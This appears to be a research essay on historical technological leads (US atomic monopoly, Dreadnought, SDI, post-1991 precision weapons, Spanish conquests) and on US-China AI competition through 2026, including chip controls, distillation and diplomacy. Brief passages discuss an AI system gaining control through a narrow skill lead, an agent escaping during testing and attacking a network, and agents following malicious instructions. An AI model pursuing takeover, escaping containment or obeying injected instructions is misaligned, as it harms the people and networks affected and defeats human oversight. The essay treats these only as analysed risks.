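Several prominent people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly before it ended. Major General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were realistic rather than idealistic, it would let only firm and trusted allies have atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's capacity to make them once it started, before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons. In April 1948 Winston Churchill,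 then leader of the British opposition, told the American ambassador that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless Soviet forces left Berlin and eastern Germany.

The military case against a preventive attack on the Soviet Union was strong, because an attack with a few dozen atomic bombs would probably have begun a long war in which the Soviet army occupied Western Europe. Many officials also thought a surprise attack was immoral and that the American public wouldn't support one. Truman said in a September 1950 broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, not of free countries.

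Officials also thought they had more time. Groves believed that the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years, partly because he thought it lacked good uranium ore. The 1947 war plan Broiler assumed a Soviet bomb by 1952. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated those dates on 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet test. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had made a much better forecast in 1944, when they warned that a capable country could catch up in three or four years.

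Preventive war became a more serious option once the monopoly was over. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) found that between 1949 and 1954 senior American officials worried a great deal about their shrinking advantage and discussed aggressive ways to exploit it. The models would predict this, since the shift in power was now close, but the United States still didn't attack.

The expected chain of events failed at two points. Until about 1949, the United States hadn't turned the atomic bomb into enough usable military power to defeat the Soviet Union quickly, and Stalin built his own bomb rather than submit. In 1950 the United States had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union an estimated five, yet Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South that year. The American stockpile grew to 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the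 U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, but by then the Soviet Union could retaliate against a first strike.

The United States sent most of its army home and built bombs slowly during its nuclear monopoly, so one could argue that the lead could have been decisive if the country had tried harder to use it. That is a reasonable point about what the monopoly made possible, but a forecaster has to predict what the leader will do with its lead, and the United States demobilised in response to public pressure after a long war.

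### HMS Dreadnought

In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with ten heavy guns where earlier ones usually had four, and with turbine engines that made it faster. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head, had championed it. Some supporters hoped that Germany would be unable to afford the new type, or would at least lose several years. British critics feared that it would help Germany instead. Britain had a huge lead in older battleships, and making them obsolete had given Germany a chance to start almost level.

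Germany laid down no new battleships for nearly two years while its designers reworked their plans. Its first ship of the new type, SMS Nassau, entered service in October 1909, 34 months after Dreadnought. By then Britain had seven, counting three battlecruisers, which were faster than battleships but had less armour. Germany still kept building, and a law of 1908 provided for four large ships a year. The British government, afraid that Germany was secretly building even faster, ordered eight in a single year. Fisher more than once suggested destroying the German fleet in harbour, and King Edward VII told him he must be mad.

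Germany did not give up for at least several years, despite hopes that it would, though from 1912 it began to give its army priority. Britain also kept its advantage, despite fears that it had thrown it away, because it could build faster and spend more. By August 1914 it had about 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, and Germany had fewer than 20. Britain's lasting advantage came more from its shipyards and its willingness to pay for them than from inventing the dreadnought, which fits Jeffrey Ding's emphasis on spreading a technology widely.

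### The Strategic Defense Initiative

President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983. It was a research programme on shooting down ballistic missiles, partly from space, so the United States was hoping for a lead it did not yet have. Some of SDI's supporters later argued that the Soviet Union saw it couldn't afford to compete and made the concessions that ended the Cold War. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has always felt that the programme played some role, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* notes that most writing on SDI has relied on American sources.

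Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on Soviet documents, mainly the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. Podvig found that the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) had almost no effect on Soviet weapons programmes for about two years. A Soviet commission concluded that even prototypes of SDI's beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet government reacted much faster to a weapon that the Americans were already testing. In November 1984, two weeks after the second American test of an anti-satellite system, it approved a similar rocket for launch from a fighter aircraft.

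In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two enormous research programmes, one mostly for ground-based missile defence and the other for weapons in space, meant to provide the technology for a multi-layered defence by 1995. Podvig found that very few of the projects were new, although the programmes look like the arms race that SDI's supporters expected. Defence ministries had bundled existing work together, even including the Mir space station, probably to get more reliable funding. A space laser called Skif, for instance, dated from 1976. In May 1987 a mock-up of it failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Soviet officials had already cancelled most of the mock-up's weapons experiments to avoid damaging arms talks, and all work on the next spacecraft stopped within months.

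By then the Soviet Union had cheaper ways to counter SDI. In October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit failed over SDI, the Politburo asked for countermeasures. The plans included decoys, manoeuvring warheads, missile engines that burned for less time, and weapons to destroy the American satellites. One design gave a heavy missile eight second stages, so it would split into many targets early in flight. Most of these ideas used proven technology. Podvig thinks they gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI, and in December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. The missile countermeasures were contingency plans, and the Soviet military never deployed them.

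Podvig found no evidence that SDI, or the response to it, added substantially to the economic burden of Soviet military spending. SDI may have worried Mikhail Gorbachev in ways that one adviser's papers don't record. But the papers are good evidence of when programmes began and whether they were new, and the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union depends on those facts. Podvig argues that SDI hindered arms control and strengthened the Soviet officials who wanted confrontation.

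The United States never built the defence that SDI proposed, so the first step in the expected chain of events never happened, but the Soviet Union responded anyway. Its response also depended on who was in charge. Soviet scientists were sceptical of beam weapons, the defence industry wanted contracts, and political leaders wanted a treaty, so Soviet policy changed between 1985 and 1987. An analyst who treated the Soviet Union as a single calculating player would probably have missed this. Some effects also took years to appear. In 1990, Soviet engineers tested a gliding warhead from this period, and Russia tested it again in 2004 in response to a different American missile defence.

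### Precision weapons after 1991

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate a decisive lead, and the war also demonstrated that lead to everyone who watched it. American aircraft used stealth, satellite navigation and guided bombs to destroy Iraqi command posts and armour, although guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the munitions they dropped. Many observers had expected a long and bloody war. Soviet military writers had predicted in the early 1980s that long-range precision weapons would transform warfare, so people in the Soviet Union understood the lead's importance before the United States fully demonstrated it.

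China responded by changing its military strategy. In *Active Defense* (2019), M. Taylor Fravel dates the change to January 1993, when new guidelines required the armed forces to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions. He argues that China adopts a new strategy when the conduct of war changes significantly and the Communist Party is united. The party was divided after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, and he argues that this delayed the decision until after the party congress in late 1992.

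China took much longer to acquire new equipment. It bought Russian fighters, submarines and destroyers during the 1990s and cut the size of its army. In 1996 it had no good way to threaten the two American carrier groups sent near Taiwan during a crisis. By about 2010 it had more than a thousand short-range missiles opposite Taiwan and a ballistic missile designed to hit aircraft carriers. It began reorganising its whole command structure in 2015.

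China partly imitated the United States and partly sought to offset American strengths near its own coast. The American lead lasted for decades in many kinds of equipment and was very useful against Iraq and Serbia, but it never allowed the United States to dictate to China, which already had nuclear weapons. The chain broke at the fourth link again, but China's response took about 20 years to become a serious military problem, and someone looking for it in 1995 might have concluded that there was no response.

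Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), compare Germany's imitation of British battleships with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. They argue that imitation has become much harder because modern weapons are so complex, and that stolen designs don't supply the experience needed to build them. Some parts of AI seem easy to imitate and others hard. A thief can copy a model's weights as a computer file, but the factories that make the best chips are probably even harder to imitate than a stealth fighter.

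### How quickly the second state catches up

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tabulated when different states acquired six strategic technologies, to assess whether a second AI project was likely to be close behind the first. The table below covers the same technologies. It uses the dates of first tests or launches, except for missiles with several independently targeted warheads, where it uses deployment dates, so its dates may not match his exactly.

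| Technology | First state | Second state | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
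| Human in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |
| Missile with several independent warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | about 5 years |

The median lag between the leader and the next project is about a year. Bostrom inferred that if AI went from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, the leader would probably finish that transition before the second project began it. If the transition took years, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

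The lags depend heavily on definitions. The device the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 wasn't the two-stage type that the United States had tested. The Soviet Union didn't test a two-stage device until November 1955, which would make the lag three years. With missiles, the definition even determines which country was first. The Soviet Union flew one first, but the United States probably had the first one ready for combat.

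The choice of technologies matters as much. All six of Bostrom's cases come from one rivalry in which both governments spent enormous sums and spied on each other. The United States had a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier 40 years before France became the second country to have one, and a stealth aircraft in service more than 30 years before China did. France and China were poorer or less interested at the time. An AI race between two rich and alarmed governments may be more like Bostrom's cases, but then the short lags would result partly from the alarm.

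The more AI speeds up research, the more AI progress a lag of the same length would represent. No weapon in the table sped up its owner's research in the way AI might.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear programme of a state without nuclear weapons. They compared pairs of states year by year and found three things that made this more likely: the two had recently fought, the state with the programme was highly autocratic, and their foreign policy interests were far apart. They also found that states would accept serious consequences for themselves if they felt threatened enough.

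These results support the theory's emphasis on how leaders expect a rival to use its power. But far more governments considered an attack than carried one out in peacetime. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as did the Soviet Union in 1969, but neither went ahead. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian facilities in 2025. None of the three countries attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the record provides little evidence about whether a state would accept the much greater risk of attacking a nuclear power's data centres.

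Rendall and colleagues give another reason to expect fewer attacks on AI. An ordinary data centre arouses less suspicion than an enrichment plant, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

Attacks meant to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons haven't always worked. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) uses Iraqi sources to argue that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor turned a hesitant, disorganised effort into a determined secret weapons programme. Iraq still had no bomb when the 1991 war interrupted the work, so supporters of such raids can say that Israel gained ten years. It's hard to know how much of that time Iraq would have needed without the raid.

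### Whether nuclear weapons help coercion

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), examined more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force other states to give something up. Nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than others. Having a larger arsenal than the target didn't help either. They argue that targets don't believe nuclear threats because using a nuclear weapon to win a limited dispute would do the attacker too much harm.

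Matthew Kroenig reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), published in the same issue. He studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, counting each state's confrontation with another as one observation, for 52 in total. The state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to get its way. His cases are closer to a contest between the United States and China than Sechser and Fuhrmann's, which mostly involve threats against states without nuclear weapons. But he has only 20 crises, a smaller sample than theirs, and someone has to judge who won each one.

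Both studies have a selection problem that could make nuclear weapons look less useful than they are. A state that expects to lose a confrontation may concede before anyone makes a threat, so the case never enters the data. Strong states may also make bigger demands, which are less likely to be met. The main effect of an AI lead might likewise be concessions that rivals make without an explicit demand.

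Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that even enormous superiority lets a state impose its will. He cites the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who have Stone Age technology and have driven away nearly everyone who tried to contact them. The wars are good evidence that it's harder to govern a country than to defeat its army. They are weaker evidence that a far superior state would struggle to defeat a rival, since the United States overthrew the Iraqi government in about three weeks in 2003. North Sentinel is a poor comparison because no government has much to gain by conquering it, as Mateusz acknowledges.

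### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

The best historical argument that a modest advantage can be decisive comes from the conquests of the early 1500s. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes three small expeditions that defeated very large societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 with perhaps one or two thousand men, and gave Portugal control of much of the Indian Ocean's trade.

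Kokotajlo argued that the invaders had some better technology, such as ships, steel, guns and horses, more experience of conquering strangers, and great skill at exploiting local divisions. They weren't better at everything, and they had far fewer people and far less wealth than their opponents. An AI system or its owner might therefore gain control without a bigger economy than everyone else's, if it was far enough ahead in a few important skills.

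Critics of the analogy point to disease and allies. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor along with a large part of the population. An earlier epidemic had probably killed the Inca ruler and helped to cause the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses that Cortés fought alongside many thousands of indigenous soldiers who had their own reasons to destroy the Aztecs. Kokotajlo's best reply about disease is his third case, because Asian populations had long lived with the same infections as Europeans. On allies, he replies that winning them over was part of the conquerors' skill. That seems right, and it is a reason to doubt that an AI leader's rivals would unite. But it also means that the outcome depended on local politics that the Spanish didn't create and couldn't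 have predicted from Spain.

The three men are famous because they succeeded, so their cases alone can't be used to estimate how often small expeditions succeeded. Others failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto led more than 600 people through what is now the southern United States from 1539. About half of them died, including de Soto, and the expedition founded no colony. Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522.

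The invaders were few, but their technological lead was large in the sense that matters for AI, since iron weapons and horses had spread through Eurasia thousands of years earlier. The conquests therefore show what a few people can do with a very large lead in some technologies. They are evidence about a lead of months only if AI could compress a comparable amount of progress into those months, and whether it could is the original disagreement about an intelligence explosion. The Aztec and Inca rulers also had no way to destroy Seville in retaliation.

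### Applying the cases to AI

None of the four modern leads made the main rival submit, but four cases can't establish much. If the cases were independent and rivals submitted to a leading great power 53% of the time, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that all four refused. But the cases aren't independent, because three involve the United States and two involve the Soviet Union as the rival.

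The period examined can change how a rival's response to a technological lead is classified. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry took four American warships, two of them steam-powered, into Edo Bay, and Japan agreed the next year to open two ports. It then spent half a century copying Western industry and weapons, and in 1905 it defeated Russia. Japan's response would count as submission in 1854 but as imitation over the next 50 years. The classification of China's response to the Gulf War also depends on the period examined.

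AI differs from all these weapons in ways that could both strengthen and weaken a lead. A government can deploy software much faster than it can build bombs or battleships, so the delay that weakened the American monopoly might be shorter. A rival might also be able to copy AI faster, because companies sell it worldwide, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI development doesn't yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A leader in AI may have a shorter monopoly than Truman did, unless its systems begin improving themselves.

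These cases are more useful for testing claims that something must happen than for estimating how likely it is. The Soviet response to SDI refutes the idea that a rival must match a programme in kind. The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 shows that a state with a monopoly doesn't always attack to keep it. But we can't use that case to estimate how likely the next leading state is to show the same restraint, since Truman's reasons included a shortage of bombs and a mistaken belief that the monopoly would last several more years.

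## How states have responded to AI leads since 2022

Governments have been reacting to a real AI lead for several years, though it is far smaller than the American lead in nuclear weapons in 1945. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and by between four and 14 months over the period.

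### How large the lead is

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score. In May 2026 Epoch AI used it to compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. Since January the open-weight models had been four months behind on average, or 8 points. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points, so it has hardly changed.

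Estimates of the lag in months depend on the method used. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, which suggests a lag of about five months. But the eight-point gap is also roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which would put the lag at more than eight months. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives a range of 148 to 159 for K2.6 and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5.

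These figures describe the past, so a leader whose research had just begun to accelerate might still be only four months ahead by this measure even as its lead was growing quickly. Public scores also leave out models that laboratories have not released.

Moonshot's larger Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, renewed debate about the gap between Chinese and US models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted Moonshot's published results. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot chose the tests, so they probably favor its model.

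In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) argues that governments pay too much attention to rankings. A Chinese model that can run a cyber campaign by itself is dangerous whether or not an American model is better. If Chinese models stay seven months behind American ones, the United States will have each new capability it develops to itself for about seven months.

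### How a lead erodes

Publishing a model is the simplest way to lose a lead, but at present open release mostly spreads the follower's technology. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open-weight models causing excitement over the previous year had all come from China, whereas earlier ones were almost always Meta's. Open release doesn't directly help China overtake the United States, but it lets Chinese laboratories build on each other's work.

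A follower can also train its own model on a large number of answers from a stronger one, a method called distillation that does not require the stronger model's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation works only if the follower can query the stronger model, and it is better suited to catching up than to overtaking.

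Unreleased models and plans can be stolen. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. Later that year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge hasn't been proven, and the White House official who cited the case didn't claim that a foreign state was behind it.

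Chinese companies have got around American export controls on chips by smuggling them and by renting access to them abroad. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed also supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. Smuggling was illegal, but the controls applied to physical exports and didn't cover renting.

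Finally, researchers elsewhere may discover the same methods themselves, which is easier once they know that something works. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the computation that OpenAI had used for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored only two points lower. Better methods or distillation could explain this, and the scores can't distinguish between them.

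### Chip controls and retaliation

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. Supporters of the controls expected them to slow Chinese AI, while critics expected them to push China into making its own chips.

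Both groups were partly right. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a fairly advanced processor made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and in May 2024 the Chinese government set up a 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) chip fund. Yet Chinese AI companies still complain of a shortage of computing power. It's hard to tell how much of the effort was a reaction to the controls, because SMIC was already making chips of a similar generation before them and China's first national chip fund dates from 2014. Podvig had the same difficulty with Soviet programmes that looked like responses to Reagan's missile defence plan.

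Retaliation is easier to date:

| American action | Chinese response | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, October 2022 | Export licences for gallium and germanium, July 2023 | 9 months |
| Wider controls, including high-bandwidth memory, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, 3 December 2024 | 1 day |
| Extension of controls to subsidiaries of listed companies, 29 September 2025 | Broad licensing of rare-earth exports, 9 October 2025 | 10 days |
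| Limits on renting chips abroad, 16 November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures, 17 November 2026 | 1 day |

The pairs are approximate, because China was also responding to tariffs and to Dutch controls on chipmaking machines. But the quicker responses are consistent with changes in Chinese law. New rules on exports with military uses took effect on 1 December 2024, two days before the ban on gallium.

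China gained more immediate leverage from restricting mineral exports than from its new chips. At the end of October 2025, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in which each government suspended its latest export controls for a year. Someone who correctly predicted in 2022 that China would try to replace American chips might still have missed the mineral restrictions, which did the most to change American policy.

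American policy was at least as hard to predict. Nvidia designed weaker chips for China that fell just within the export limits, and the United States banned their sale to China in 2023. It restricted another chip designed for China, the H20, in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

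Opponents thought that the H200 would help China catch up, while supporters thought that it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. So far it has done little of either, because China has bought so few. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blames the shortage of orders on China's attempt to build its own chips, in which he thinks it is probably many years behind. He was defending American policy, so his estimate of the gap deserves some caution. But the small number of orders suggests that Beijing will give up some AI progress now to be less dependent later. (Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad, which made the H200 less valuable to them.)

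In November 2026 the US government tried to close that route. A new rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A leading developer uses tens of thousands of such chips. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so countries that had hoped to host data centres for both the US and China now find it harder to avoid choosing between them.

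A disagreement inside the US government affected the timing. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid upsetting relations with China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known opponent of the controls, had resigned days earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Forecasters could not have predicted this sequence of events from the size of the American lead.

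China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States kept its restrictions, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. But Xi hosted Trump in Shenzhen two days later. Both governments had other interests to protect, including the trade truce, which was due to expire in January according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

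### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem at length before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had been previewed four months earlier, on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for the model underlying R1 cost about $5.6 million. That figure excluded salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, but many people took it as the full cost of matching the United States.

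A week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, wiping out almost $600 billion. Investors feared that if good models needed less computing, developers would buy fewer chips. But cheaper AI didn't reduce demand for computing over the following months, and by July Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, more than before the fall.

Policymakers drew opposite lessons from R1. Some concluded that chip controls had failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that they mattered more than ever, because a company that could do so much with limited hardware would do even more with better hardware. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 controls, so R1 was weak evidence about the stricter controls that followed.

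Several governments treated DeepSeek's R1 model as a security problem. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app over privacy, Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads. In China, companies and local governments rushed to adopt R1, and Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder to a meeting with the country's leading entrepreneurs.

The United States also imitated its rival. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American open-weight models, and in August OpenAI released its first open-weight language model in more than five years. Under the plan, the government was also to examine Chinese models for security risks. In one resulting test, cited by Remler, agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. In this case the leader was changing its policy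 because its lead had turned out to be smaller than it thought, whereas in a chain that begins with one state's lead, the rival usually responds to the leader.

### The cyber-capable models of 2026

In 2026, the leading American AI companies began to withhold capabilities they could have sold. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group.

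Chinese companies could therefore neither buy these capabilities nor easily distil them. Zhou Hongyi was referring to this when he complained about "one-way transparency" after Mythos appeared. A lead of a few months could have lasting effects in cybersecurity, because a flaw that an American company finds and repairs in that time stays repaired. But the advantage is less one-sided than Zhou suggested, because much of the world runs the same software, and a repair to a widely used program also protects Chinese users who install it.

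Allied governments also wanted access, and some got it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined Astra before its release. Others became more interested in sovereign AI, especially after Anthropic suspended Fable 5. Trump offered India, Australia and Japan closer cooperation on AI. These reactions are mostly consistent with the theory that third states will hedge.

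Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that rivals would sabotage a state that bid for dominance. The public reactions to Mythos and Astra were complaints, requests for access and diplomacy. These reactions aren't a fair test of the prediction, because sabotage might well be secret and neither model was an obvious bid for world dominance. Bessent responded to the cyber danger by arguing that American laboratories had to stay ahead, because their lead was the best defence against Chinese models already being used in attacks.

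The summer's incidents also made Washington worry about American models. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes one in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. On 4 October Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal AI policy. Clayton wants AI companies to report incidents promptly and to take responsibility when their products break into websites.

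Despite its name, the Super Intelligence Force does not necessarily deal with superintelligence in the usual sense. An executive order of 29 September adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI in general, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force's members include the vice president and the defence secretary. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle threats to power, water, finance and other essential services, and it will consider whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to report security breaches. This is much less than the partial nationalisation Aschenbrenner expected, though the recommendations aren't due until early 2027.

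### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI, but regular meetings didn't follow. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The new talks grew out of trade negotiations. In September 2026, US and Chinese trade teams discussed AI in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Days later, after Trump and Xi met, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

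Bessent described the dialogue's aims in a speech in early November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expects the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences. Officials planned the first session around the Shenzhen summit, just as the argument over rented chips began.

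After the summit, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human must always be involved in major military operations. This agreement is broader but vaguer than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In China's official account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

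Even a written promise to keep people involved would leave open how much they must do, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendations in a few seconds is technically involved. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments specify which decisions must stay with people. He also thinks researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

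The incident channel may be more useful, because it doesn't require either side to slow down or reveal much about its best models. If an American agent escaped during a test and attacked a Chinese network, a quick warning could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But Beijing would have to believe the warning, and a government that had attacked deliberately would also have reason to call it an accident.

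None of these talks limits the American lead. Bessent said the military understanding wouldn't affect the competition, and Washington tightened its chip controls in the same week. The two governments are bargaining over shared dangers while competing for the AI lead. Theories in which a rival either bargains or competes don't describe this very well.

### Whether Chinese leaders think they are racing to AGI

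American leaders often describe AI as a race. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they don't think China appears determined to race to superintelligence yet. These beliefs matter because, as Burdette and Demelash argued, leaders who expect AGI to be decisive have more reason to consider a preventive attack.

Much of Chinese policy treats AI as an important industry, not as a race to AGI. The AI Plus initiative of 2025 aims to spread AI through the economy and government. The authorities have also let companies publish the weights of many of China's best models, which they would presumably stop if they believed Chinese laboratories were close to a decisive advantage. The small number of H200 orders also suggests this, since a country in an all-out race would probably buy every chip it could.

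Remler gives evidence that China has greater ambitions. Its 15th Five-Year Plan puts AI first among "frontier technologies", ahead of quantum computing and fusion, and Xi has called technology the main arena of international competition. Remler also thinks that open release suits the Communist Party, because foreigners who adopt Chinese models become dependent on China. Open release can therefore be part of a serious rivalry for influence and markets, rather than for a sudden breakthrough.

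Official documents don't make clear whether the Chinese government is aiming for AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. English translations often render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot. Some Chinese companies are clearer about their goals, though the government may not share them. DeepSeek says it is trying to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has talked about artificial superintelligence as a goal.

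The public evidence favours Rendall and colleagues, though secret plans wouldn't appear in it. Chinese leaders could also change their minds quickly. DeepSeek's founder went from relative obscurity to meeting Xi in about a month, and a visible American breakthrough could have a much larger effect than R1 did.

### Why a short lead is a limited test

The record since 2022 suggests that the direction of a rival's response can be predicted fairly well. Many analysts expected China to invest in its own chips and retaliate against US export controls, and it did both. They had much more trouble predicting when and how China would respond, and what the United States would do as the leader. Washington tightened its controls for three years, relaxed some of them in 2025 and tightened them again in late 2026, although its lead on Epoch AI's index never disappeared.

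These four peaceful years are reassuring about leads of a few months, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a decisive lead would provoke an attack. Suppose an analyst gives even odds to two theories, one in which a nuclear-armed rival would attack to prevent a decisive lead and one in which it wouldn't. Both predict peace while the lead is only a few months and the follower keeps catching up. If such peace were 97% likely under the first theory and 99% likely under the second, observing it would lower the first theory's probability only from 50% to 49.5%.

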